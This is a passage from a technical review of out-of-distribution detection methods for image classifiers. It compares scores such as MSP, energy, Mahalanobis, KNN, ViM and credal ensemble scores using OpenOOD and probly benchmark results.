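Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, switching from MSP to energy cut the share of OOD images accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks ID images above OOD images across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on Textures and SVHN. All six datasets contain house numbers, textures or scenes, so this is a far-OOD result. Zhang and colleagues later excluded one of them, LSUN-Resize, because visible resizing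 artefacts make detection trivial.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. But the cross-entropy loss alone doesn't determine the energy, which weakens their argument. The loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so adding any amount c(x) to all of an image's logits leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the energy by c(x).

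Training tends to lower the energy of training images. A gradient step on the logits raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that class's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. Once p exceeds one half, the step raises the log-sum-exp, which lowers the energy. Whether training also lowers the energy of unfamiliar images is an empirical question.

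The maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest logit. The log-sum-exp used in the energy score is never below the largest logit and never more than ln K above it, so the two scores usually rank images similarly. They can disagree when several classes have high logits. For example, the logits (4.5, 0, 0) have a higher maximum than (4, 4, 0), so the first image is more familiar by MLS. But their energies are −4.52 and −4.70, so the second is more familiar by energy, even though its top two classes are tied. An energy detector could therefore accept a new animal that strongly resembles two known ones, while an entropy detector would flag it.

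Energy can also depend too much on which class the network predicts, because a trained classifier can give some classes systematically larger logits than others (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026). In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard subtract the average in-distribution logit vector before computing the energy, but they recommend this adjusted score as one part of a combined detector, not as a replacement for plain energy.

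### Distance from the training features

The Mahalanobis score uses the features and ignores the logits. It treats each class as a cloud of points in feature space, with its own mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The squared distance to class k is

Mₖ(x) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

and the OOD score is the smallest Mₖ. The inverse covariance scales each direction by how much the training features vary along it, so a small deviation counts heavily where training images hardly vary.

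This gives weight to features that have nothing to do with telling the classes apart. The relative Mahalanobis score (RMDS) corrects for that by fitting one more Gaussian, to all the training images regardless of class, and subtracting the distance to it:

relative score = minₖ Mₖ(x) − M₀(x)

Suppose there are two features and two equally common classes, with means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Across all images, the first feature has a variance of 10 because the class means differ in that feature, while the second still has a variance of 1.

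| Features of the image | Nearest-class distance | Background distance | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 3), unusual only in the second feature | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

The Mahalanobis score is the same for the second and third images. The relative score flags only the image midway between the classes, and rates (3, 3) as no more unusual than a class mean. That helps if the second feature records something like brightness, which varies among ordinary images, but it also means the score misses an unknown class that differs from the known ones only in that feature.

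In real networks, detection is much better with the correction. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues found that switching from plain Mahalanobis to the relative version raised AUROC from 58.7% to 80.2% on near-OOD and from 69.4% to 82.9% on far-OOD.

Another correction, Mahalanobis++, appeared in 2025. According to *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), it scales every feature vector to length one before computing the distances. A further variant, *MahaVar* (2026), adds a term for how much an image's distances to the different class means vary. It beat Mahalanobis++ on all three networks tested. Among the detectors compared, it had the best overall results on two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, and was competitive on ResNet-50.

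Nearest-neighbour detection (KNN) scores an image by the distance from z to the k-th closest training image in feature space. It doesn't assume that classes form Gaussian clouds, so it works for classes of any shape. However, the detector has to store the training features and search them for every image, which for ImageNet means 1.28 million vectors. Like the Mahalanobis score, it fails when the network maps an unknown object close to known ones, because the distance is then small even if the object looks very different to a person.

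### Feature norm and GradNorm

Feature norm is the length of z. Halving z halves every logit, apart from the constants bₖ, so shrinking the feature vector moves the logits towards zero. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) calls energy, maximum logit and GradNorm "magnitude aware" for this reason, and classes MSP as insensitive to the norm.

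MSP also responds to the norm. For example, halving the logits (4, 1, 0) lowers the largest probability from 0.936 to 0.736. MSP doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount, and it barely changes once the top logit is far ahead, because the largest probability is then already close to 1.

GradNorm is the score with the most direct link to feature norm. It measures how far the network's probabilities are from uniform, using the KL divergence, and then takes the size of that divergence's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. A large gradient indicates a familiar image. For the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, the derivative with respect to logit k is p(k) − 1/K. Each weight multiplies one feature zⱼ, so the derivative with respect to that weight is (p(k) − 1/K) zⱼ. Adding up the absolute values over all the weights gives a product:

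GradNorm(x) = Σⱼ |zⱼ| × Σₖ |p(k) − 1/K|

The first factor in the GradNorm score is the feature norm, measured as a sum of absolute values. The second measures confidence, and equals 2(1 − m/K) when the probability is spread evenly over m of the K classes. With K = 10, raising m from 1 to 5 lowers this factor from 1.8 to 1.0. With K = 1,000, as on ImageNet, the same change lowers it only from 1.998 to 1.990. GradNorm on ImageNet is therefore almost purely a feature-norm detector, and an image that excites many features will pass as in-distribution even if the network spreads its probability over several classes.

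With a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, GradNorm's AUROC was 73.0% on near-OOD, 3 points below MSP, and 90.3% on far-OOD, 5 points above it. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC was 54.9% on near-OOD and 57.6% on far-OOD, not much better than guessing. Most predictions on CIFAR-10 are confident enough to make the second factor in the score almost constant, so this result suggests that the feature norm carried little information in those networks.

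That seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found larger feature magnitudes for ID images than for OOD images in a CIFAR-10 network. But they measured magnitude after training an extra layer that reduced the features to two dimensions, and the magnitude of that two-dimensional vector may not behave like that of the full feature vector.

### ViM, ReAct and ASH

ViM combines features and logits. It first finds the directions in feature space along which the training images vary most. Any part of z outside those directions is a residual, r(z), which should be small for familiar images. ViM scales the residual's length by a constant α and adds it to the list of logits as if it belonged to an extra class, "none of these". The softmax probability of the extra class is the OOD score, and it ranks images in the same order as

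α ‖r(z)‖ + E(x)

So ViM is the energy score plus a penalty for unusual features. ViM raises its OOD score when the residual is long, whereas in GradNorm a long feature vector is a sign of familiarity. ViM gains nothing over energy if a new class is a new combination of the usual features, because the residual is then as small as for a known class.

ReAct and ASH change the features before computing a score from the logits, usually the energy. ReAct caps every activation at a fixed level. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of four features. An ID image with features (2, 2, 1, 1) has a logit of 6, and an OOD image with features (0, 0, 0, 7) has a logit of 7, so the OOD image appears more likely to be ID. A cap of 2 leaves the ID image's logit at 6 and lowers the OOD image's to 2. Capping helps if OOD images produce a few very large activations, but it does harm if a known class depends on such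 activations.

ASH removes a large share of each image's activations, those below a percentile computed for that image, and simplifies or rescales the rest. The idea is that the strongest features carry the evidence for a class and the weak ones mostly add noise. Neither method helps much when an unknown object strongly activates the features of a known class.

### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues computed all of these scores on the same networks. The table gives AUROC in per cent, near-OOD first and far-OOD second. The figures for the first three ID datasets are averages over three trained ResNet-18s, and those for ImageNet-1K come from one ResNet-50.

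| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
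| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 / 57.6 | 70.1 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 84.3 | 73.0 / 90.3 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| MDSEns | 60.4 / 73.9 | 46.3 / 66.0 | 54.3 / 69.3 | 49.7 / 67.5 |

MDSEns, in the bottom row, uses only one network, so its poor results are no evidence about deep ensembles.

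Among the ten detectors other than MDSEns, MSP ranks higher on near-OOD than on far-OOD. It ranks fourth on near-OOD and sixth on far-OOD with CIFAR-10, fourth and eighth with CIFAR-100, first and seventh with 200 ImageNet classes, and fifth and ninth with all 1,000. In the 200-class test, the best near-OOD score of any post-hoc method, 83.7%, also came from softmax probabilities, computed after dividing the logits by a constant chosen to improve calibration.

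Detectors that use features improve on MSP mainly on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, ViM scores 7.5 points higher than MSP on far-OOD but 3.9 points lower on near-OOD. On CIFAR-100, relative Mahalanobis scores 5.2 points higher than MSP on far-OOD and ties with it on near-OOD. CIFAR-10 is an exception, as KNN beats MSP by 2.6 points on near-OOD and 2.2 on far-OOD.

Ensemble entropy is also computed from softmax probabilities. If an ensemble only made those probabilities somewhat better, it would tend to rank higher among detectors on near-OOD than on far-OOD, even if its raw score were lower on near-OOD. That pattern would be the reverse of what the common summary about ensembles suggests.

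The ranking may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues tuned the detectors. MSP and energy have no settings to tune, but ReAct requires a threshold for capping activations, and ASH requires a percentage of activations to remove. The researchers chose such settings by their AUROC on OOD validation images. For ImageNet, those images come from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the far-OOD test sets, though the researchers kept the two sets separate. For the CIFAR datasets, they come from Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD source. The tuning on ImageNet therefore favours detectors that are good at far-OOD detection, and someone without OOD validation images could get worse results.

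### How far single datasets drive the pattern

Group averages hide large differences between datasets. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists AUROCs for each dataset with a ResNet-50 and ImageNet-1K. The first two columns of scores are for near-OOD datasets, and the other three are for far-OOD datasets.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
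|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 | 84.9 |
| KNN | 62.6 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 97.1 | 87.0 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 78.6 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 90.5 |

KNN's far-OOD average is 5.0 points higher than MSP's, almost entirely because of Textures, and KNN does worse than MSP on iNaturalist. Textures also accounts for about 70% of ViM's far-OOD gain. Plain Mahalanobis is the extreme case, with 89.8% on Textures and 63.7% on iNaturalist. Much of the apparent strength of feature-based detectors on far-OOD data could therefore come from responding to style.

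The near-OOD deficit is just as concentrated, with most of it on SSB-hard. KNN trails MSP by 9.5 points on SSB-hard and by 0.3 on NINCO, and ViM trails by 6.6 and 1.3. Since SSB-hard is also the contaminated dataset, it is safer to say that KNN and ViM have no advantage on near-OOD detection than that they are clearly bad at it.

The concentration of gains on Textures may also be specific to ResNet-50. With a second architecture in the same paper, ViM outperformed MSP by 5 to 8 points on each of the three far-OOD datasets.

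### Missing familiar features

Energy, maximum logit and feature-norm detectors all rely on unfamiliar images producing weaker responses. One explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that these detectors work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of something new. A network trained on known classes learns features that help distinguish them. An image of something else activates fewer of these features, so its feature vector has a smaller norm and its logits are lower.

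The hypothesis predicts that detectors will wrongly flag a known object as OOD when it is mostly hidden, because its usual features are missing. It also predicts that they will wrongly accept an unknown object as in-distribution when it appears beside a known one, because the known object supplies enough familiar features to keep the logits high. The flying fox pictured with oranges is an example of the second mistake.

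It also implies that a new class can go undetected if it shares features with the old ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently mistake new categories for known ones that they closely resemble. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a different failure, in which the unusual part of an image is a new feature that the pre-trained network doesn't represent well. A detector that measures only familiar features consistently misses it.

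ViM's results suggest that the hypothesis is incomplete. ViM adds to the energy score a residual that measures activity outside the usual directions, which is closer to detecting something new than to detecting that something is missing. If networks held no information about what is new, the residual should not help, but ViM beats energy on far-OOD with all four ID datasets. On near-OOD it beats energy only with CIFAR-10, so the hypothesis may be more accurate for unfamiliar objects than for unfamiliar textures.

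Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose a related explanation, the attenuation hypothesis. The network multiplies each feature by a weight before adding it to a logit, and training makes many of those weights small. A feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.05 to the logit, so energy and maximum logit barely reflect it, even though the strong activation could indicate an unknown object. *COSTARR* therefore uses both the unweighted features and their products with the weights. Removing either part made detection worse, and the complete method significantly outperformed earlier ones on several architectures. These results support the view that the logits lose useful information, but they don't establish that small weights are the main reason detectors fail.

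### Magnitude-sensitive scores and the choice of network

Wang and colleagues made the broadest case for scores that respond to magnitude. They trained ResNet-18s and averaged five runs on each of two kinds of test. In the first, they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six other datasets, the same mixture of house numbers, textures and scenes that Liu and colleagues used. In the second, they trained on some classes of a dataset and treated as unknown either held-out classes or classes from a similar dataset. Maximum logit and energy tended to do best across both. In larger ImageNet-based tests, maximum logit still did well, but a method that trains on example outliers lost most of its advantage.

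The OpenOOD results support this only for far-OOD, where energy beats MSP with all four ID datasets. On near-OOD, energy is within a point of MSP with all four and slightly below it with three. GradNorm's near-failure on CIFAR-10 is also hard to reconcile with any general claim about magnitude.

The ranking of detectors changes with the network. Zhang and colleagues found that ReAct and ASH, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on vision transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did better there. The transformers classified ImageNet about five points more accurately than the ResNet-50 but showed no clear advantage in OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most post-hoc methods were designed with convolutional networks such as ResNets in mind.

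More recent results are consistent with this. Gursoy and Mansard compared detectors using the OpenOOD groups for ImageNet on four networks, including RegNet, another convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Each AUROC in the table is the mean of the near-OOD and far-OOD averages, so the table is evidence of overall rank but doesn't separate near-OOD from far-OOD performance.

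| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| Maximum logit | 83.0 | 91.9 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 92.1 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| KNN | 80.6 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| ViM | 82.4 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| ReAct | 85.5 | 83.6 | 77.5 | 81.9 |

Energy scores 5 points higher than MSP on RegNet and 9 points lower on ViT-B/16. Using the overall level of the logits can therefore hurt detection as well as help it, presumably because that level varies among a transformer's ID images for reasons unrelated to familiarity. ASH averages 87.0% on ResNet-50 but only 52.4%, close to chance, on ViT-B/16. GradNorm drops to 56.9% on RegNet.

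CADRef had the highest average over the four networks, 87.1%, among the 15 existing detectors in that comparison. It compares an image's features with those typical of the predicted class. GEN, a generalised form of entropy, came second at 86.2%. So an entropy-based score can compete with the best feature-based methods, and an ensemble that beats MSP may not beat the best score available from a single network's output.

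The training recipe also affects results, even when the architecture and detector stay the same. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each image into the training data, raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 77.5% for MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH. ASH's lead over MSP more than doubled, from 2.2 to 4.7 points.

Newer kinds of detector still tend to gain most on far-OOD. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how a network's predictions change when its weights move slightly from their trained values. One version of the method beat the post-hoc baselines on far-OOD with both CIFAR datasets, and another was competitive but did not beat the best baseline.

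Pre-training on much more data raises the scores further but doesn't close the gap between near and far OOD detection. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to compare each image with descriptions of things outside the known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the method's AUROC was 99.97% on MNIST digits and 84.2% on CIFAR-10.

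## Where ensembles rank in the published comparisons

Whether an ensemble does better on near-OOD or far-OOD can depend on whether it is judged by raw AUROC, gain over a single network, or rank among detectors. Suppose an ensemble scores 80% on near-OOD and 90% on far-OOD, a single network scores 75% and 89%, and the best rival detector scores 79% and 95%. The ensemble's raw AUROC is higher on far-OOD, but its gain over the single network is larger on near-OOD (5 points against 1), and it beats the rival only on near-OOD.

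A benchmark can measure all three only if it includes an ensemble, a comparable single network and a range of other detectors. Yang and colleagues published a table that includes these in 2022, and Hofman and colleagues published another in November 2026.

### The deep-ensemble row in OpenOOD v1

Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of LeNet, a small network, on the MNIST digits, and ensembles of ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. The table gives AUROC in per cent, near-OOD first and far-OOD second. The bottom row gives the ensemble's rank among the methods with a result in that column, including some that change how the network trains.

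| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96.1 / 99.4 | 90.6 / 93.2 | 82.7 / 80.7 |
| MSP | 91.5 / 98.5 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 77.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.7 / 98.7 | 87.9 / 91.0 | 80.5 / 81.4 |
| Maximum logit | 92.5 / 99.1 | 86.1 / 88.8 | 81.0 / 78.6 |
| Energy | 90.8 / 98.8 | 87.4 / 88.9 | 71.3 / 68.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0 / 98.1 | 66.5 / 88.8 | 51.4 / 70.1 |
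| KNN | 96.5 / 96.7 | 90.5 / 92.8 | 79.9 / 82.2 |
| ViM | 94.6 / 99.0 | 88.0 / 92.7 | 74.9 / 82.4 |
| GradNorm | 76.6 / 96.4 | 54.8 / 53.4 | 70.4 / 67.2 |
| Ensemble's rank | 3rd / joint 3rd of 30 | 4th / 5th of 33 | 1st / 9th of 33 |

By raw score, the common summary holds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the ensemble scored about 3 points higher on far-OOD than on near-OOD, but not on CIFAR-100, where it scored 2 points higher on near-OOD. MSP on a single network shows the same pattern on all three datasets, so the pattern probably comes from the datasets rather than from ensembling.

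The ensemble's gain over MSP was not clearly larger on either near-OOD or far-OOD data. It was 4.6 points on near-OOD and 0.9 on far-OOD with MNIST, 3.7 and 3.6 with CIFAR-10, and 2.6 and 3.1 with CIFAR-100. The MNIST figures exaggerate the difference because MSP already scored 98.5% on far-OOD, which left only 1.5 points to gain. As a share of the gap between MSP's score and 100%, the gain was slightly larger on far-OOD with all three datasets.

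The ensemble's rankings in the table contradict the common summary. Its 82.7% is the best CIFAR-100 near-OOD score, 1.7 points ahead of maximum logit. On CIFAR-100 far-OOD, eight methods beat it, including ViM and KNN. Temperature scaling also beat it, though it only divides one network's logits by a constant before the softmax. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble beat every post-hoc detector on both near-OOD and far-OOD, and the few methods that beat it all change how the network is trained.

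The ensemble ranks lower on far-OOD mainly because feature-based detectors improve more on MSP there. On CIFAR-100, ViM and KNN beat MSP by 4.8 and 4.6 points on far-OOD but don't beat it on near-OOD. The ensemble improves on MSP by a similar amount in both groups, so it ranks first only on near-OOD.

Yang and colleagues also ran four open-set tests, which train a network on some classes of a dataset and treat the remaining classes as unknown. The known and unknown images come from the same source and differ little in style, so these tests resemble near-OOD detection. The ensemble averaged 86.1%, the highest of any method, against 85.5% for KNN and 83.9% for MSP. It didn't come first in any single test, but it was close to the top in all four. This is further evidence that ensembles don't rank badly on unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones.

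### Weak points of the 2022 figures

Each result comes from a single training run, so small leads are weak evidence. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks per CIFAR dataset, and the standard deviation of MSP's near-OOD score was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on CIFAR-100. Given this variation, the ensemble's 0.1-point lead over KNN on CIFAR-10 is noise, but its 1.7-point lead on CIFAR-100 is probably real. The ensemble also trails ViM by 1.7 points in far-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, but that gap is less certain because ViM's score there had a standard deviation of 0.62.

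The energy row for CIFAR-100 looks wrong. Energy and maximum logit usually rank images in nearly the same order, yet energy scores about 10 points lower in both groups. In version 1.5, energy scores 80.9% and 79.8% on CIFAR-100, within 0.2 points of maximum logit. That release fixed bugs in the code, which may explain the change. The ensemble's 11-point lead over energy on near-OOD in 2022 should therefore be closer to 2 points.

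The ensemble was also a better classifier, with 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against 77.1% for the single network. More accurate classifiers often detect OOD inputs better, so a more accurate single network might have achieved some of the same gain. CutMix, which trains one network on images with patches pasted in from other images, allows a rough check. It raised accuracy to 79.2%, and its AUROC was 0.6 points above MSP's on near-OOD and 1.6 above on far-OOD. At that rate, the ensemble's extra accuracy would account for about 1.0 of its 2.6-point gain on near-OOD and 2.6 of its 3.1-point gain on far-OOD. This calculation is unreliable because CutMix also changes how confident the network is, but it doesn't suggest that accuracy explains the near-OOD gain better than the far-OOD one.

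The paper doesn't state how many members the ensemble had or whether the score computed from them was ensemble entropy, disagreement or the ensemble's own MSP. Five members is a reasonable guess, because training and testing the ensemble took 15,380 seconds, about five times the 3,086 seconds for a single network trained with Mixup, another augmentation method.

The 2022 table also has no ImageNet ensemble, because Yang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run training methods at that scale. Version 1.5 doesn't include deep ensembles in its main table or its list of supported methods.

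Near-OOD results on CIFAR-100 can be roughly compared across the two versions, since the scores of MSP, maximum logit, KNN and ViM changed by 0.3 points or less. The ensemble's 82.7% would still beat every post-hoc detector in the version 1.5 table, where the best reached 81.1%. Far-OOD results can't be compared this way because the two versions use different datasets for that group.

### Ten-member ensembles in the probly benchmark

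Hofman and colleagues compared uncertainty methods, including ten-member deep ensembles, on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, averaging results over three runs. They scored each method by its epistemic uncertainty, which for a deep ensemble means disagreement among its members, so the results don't directly show how well ensemble entropy performs.

Their groups contain fewer datasets than OpenOOD's. The far-OOD group for ImageNet is iNaturalist and Textures, without OpenImage-O, and the near-OOD group for CIFAR-10 is only CIFAR-100. The table again lists near-OOD first.

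| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 77.7 / 77.9 | 87.2 / 91.2 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 78.8 / 80.3 | 87.4 / 91.9 |
| One network, Laplace approximation | 78.5 / 82.1 | 86.8 / 90.1 |
| One network, DDU | 68.1 / 79.8 | 89.9 / 93.5 |
| Ten output layers on one shared network | 68.1 / 73.3 | 50.2 / 49.8 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 78.3 / 82.0 | 90.1 / 92.8 |
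| Deep ensemble's rank | 7th / 6th of 24 | 4th / 5th of 27 |

The ensemble's raw score is higher on far-OOD than on near-OOD data with both ID datasets, which matches the common summary. On ImageNet, though, the difference comes entirely from SSB-hard, where the ensemble scored 71.7% and about four in ten images show a known class. On NINCO, the other near-OOD dataset, it scored 84.9%, higher than its 82.5% on Textures and 81.5% on iNaturalist, which are both far-OOD. With CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored slightly higher on CIFAR-100 (90.1%), a near-OOD dataset, than on Places365 (89.7%), a far-OOD dataset of scenery.

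The ensemble's gain over a single network depends on the ID dataset. On ImageNet the gain was larger on far-OOD (4.1 points) than on near-OOD (0.6), while on CIFAR-10 it was larger on near-OOD (2.9) than on far-OOD (1.6). The CIFAR-10 contrast is less certain than it looks, because the single network's far-OOD score varied by 1.4 points across the three runs.

The ensemble ranks one place lower on near-OOD than on far-OOD with ImageNet, and one place higher with CIFAR-10. These ranks aren't comparable with the 2022 ranks because the table compares uncertainty methods and omits energy, ViM and KNN.

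### What the single network and the members have in common

Hofman and colleagues don't name the score they used for the single network, but it was probably the entropy of its softmax output. Temperature scaling changed the network's AUROC, which rules out maximum logit, because dividing every logit by the same constant doesn't change how that score ranks the inputs. The paper also lists the energy score and MSP among the methods that the software did not yet include.

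If so, the comparison changes both the number of networks, from one to ten, and the score, from entropy to disagreement. Comparing the entropy of one network with the ensemble entropy of ten would better isolate the effect of adding members, but the benchmark doesn't report ensemble entropy for OOD detection. The 0.6-point gain on near-OOD could therefore combine a larger benefit from averaging with a loss from switching to disagreement.

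The ImageNet members aren't fully independent either. Hofman and colleagues start all ten from the same pretrained weights and fine-tune each for 20 passes through the training data, relying on the randomness of training to make them differ. The CIFAR-10 members start from separate random weights, as in the original recipe for deep ensembles. Members that share a starting point may have similar features and make the same mistakes, which would limit their disagreement. This could account for some of the difference between the two ID datasets, and it makes the ImageNet result weak evidence about ensembles whose members train from scratch.

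The sub-ensemble, in the fifth row of the table, is an extreme case of sharing in the same benchmark, with ten output layers trained on top of one shared network. Disagreement among those layers detected unfamiliar images no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of about 50%. DARE, an ensemble method whose loss function encourages diversity among members, also scored below the ordinary ensemble in both groups on CIFAR-10, at 87.9% and 91.4%.

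The single ImageNet network was also a weak baseline on far-OOD. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring*, MSP on a ResNet-50 averaged 85.4% over iNaturalist and Textures, 7.5 points above this single network and 3.4 points above the ensemble of ten, probably because the networks were trained differently. The ensemble gained 4.1 points over the single network, but ensembling might add less to a network that already detects far-OOD images well.

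### Four scores from the same ten networks

Hofman and colleagues also tested other measures of disagreement on the same trained members. One, based on zero-one loss, takes the class ŷ that the ensemble predicts and measures how far each member's top probability exceeds its probability for that class:

(1/M) Σₘ ( maxₖ pₘ(k) − pₘ(ŷ) )

Another, based on the Brier score, is the variance of the members' probabilities around their average, summed over classes:

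(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ ( pₘ(k) − q(k) )²

The next table adds a credal score, explained below. The zero-one and variance rows average the results that the paper gives for each dataset.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 77.7 / 77.9 | 87.2 / 91.2 |
| Ten members, zero-one | 72.2 / 75.8 | 79.9 / 84.5 |
| Ten members, variance | 74.6 / 79.1 | 89.3 / 92.0 |
| Ten members, disagreement | 78.3 / 82.0 | 90.1 / 92.8 |
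| Ten members, credal | 80.0 / 82.8 | 91.8 / 95.2 |

Whether an ensemble of ten networks beats a single network can depend on the score used. On ImageNet near-OOD, the same ten networks are 3.1 points worse than a single network when scored by variance and 2.3 points better with the credal score. The zero-one measure does worse than the single network in every comparison. It equals zero whenever all the members predict the same class, which they do for most images, both ID and OOD, so it can't rank those images against each other.

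On ImageNet, the credal score also raises the ensemble's gain from 0.6 to 2.3 points on near-OOD and from 4.1 to 4.9 on far-OOD. The far-OOD gain is still larger, but the very small near-OOD gain was due more to using disagreement as the score than to the ensemble itself. On CIFAR-10, the gains become 4.6 points on near-OOD and 4.0 on far-OOD.

### How a credal score works

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as plausible predictions for one image. The credal wrapper, the method in the table above, builds the set from the ensemble's members without further training. For each class it finds the lowest and the highest probability that any member gives. The set Q then contains every distribution whose probabilities all lie within those limits. The score is the range of entropies in the set:

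credal score = max H(p) − min H(p), over all p in Q

This score is never lower than disagreement. The set contains the average prediction q, so its maximum entropy is at least the ensemble entropy H(q). It also contains every member's prediction, so its minimum entropy is no higher than the most confident member's, and therefore no higher than the members' average entropy. The difference between the maximum and minimum is therefore at least H(q) minus the average entropy, which is disagreement.

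Some cases with ten members show where the two scores differ.

| Members' predictions | Disagreement | Credal score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten: (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Five: (0.95, 0.05); five: (0.05, 0.95) | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Nine: (0.95, 0.05); one: (0.05, 0.95) | 0.206 | 0.495 |
| Five: (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01); five: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.320 | 1.219 |

When one of ten members predicts a different class from the other nine, the credal score rises as much as it does in an even split, but disagreement is less than half its even-split value. The credal score also responds strongly when some members are confident and others are uncertain, as in the bottom row. Disagreement between ten members can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, but the credal score can. If one member assigns all its probability to one class and another spreads it evenly over 1,000 classes, the entropies in the set range from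 0 to ln 1,000, or 6.91.

Either property could help with unfamiliar images that fool most members but not all. Hofman and colleagues don't test which one matters. The exact shape of the set seems to make little difference. Credal ensembling, which allows only mixtures of the members' predictions, scored 80.0% and 82.5% on ImageNet and 91.8% and 95.1% on CIFAR-10. Because the credal score depends on extremes, one badly trained member could inflate it on ordinary images. Like disagreement, it also misses images that leave every member equally undecided, as the top row of the table shows.

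### Credal sets from one network

Obtaining a credal set from an ensemble takes a lot of compute. In *probly*, ensemble-based methods took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single model. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that needs only one trained network in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*. The method adds a constant to one class's logit on every image and finds how far that constant can move, up or down, before the likelihood of the training labels falls below a chosen fraction of its maximum. The resulting range of probabilities for each class defines the credal set.

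Suppose the constant for a class can range from −1 to 1. An image with a probability of 0.5 for that class then gets a range from 0.27 to 0.73, while an image with 0.99 gets a range from 0.973 to 0.996. Because the constants are the same for every image, the set depends only on the network's original softmax probabilities and adds no information from a second network.

The evidence conflicts on whether the single-network version is good enough. In the decalibration paper, ensemble-based credal methods had only slightly higher AUROCs than it did on CIFAR-10. In *probly*, by many of the same researchers, it scored 61.6% on near-OOD and 60.0% on far-OOD with CIFAR-10, at least 30 points below the credal wrapper. On ImageNet it scored 64.4% and 67.8%, well below the plain single network. The allowed loss of likelihood may explain the discrepancy, since it controls the width of the sets and Hofman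 and colleagues fixed it at one half. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, strong results can be attributed only to credal methods that train several networks.

### Cheaper rivals in the same benchmark

Temperature scaling weakens the case for the ensemble on ImageNet more than any other competitor, because it scored 78.8% on near-OOD with one network, half a point above the disagreement score of a ten-network ensemble. Hofman and colleagues chose the temperature by how well the probabilities fit held-out ID data, so the method needed no OOD examples. The ensemble was 1.7 points better on ImageNet far-OOD, and it was better on both near-OOD and far-OOD on CIFAR-10. With the credal score, the ensemble also beats temperature scaling on ImageNet near-OOD, by 1.2 points.

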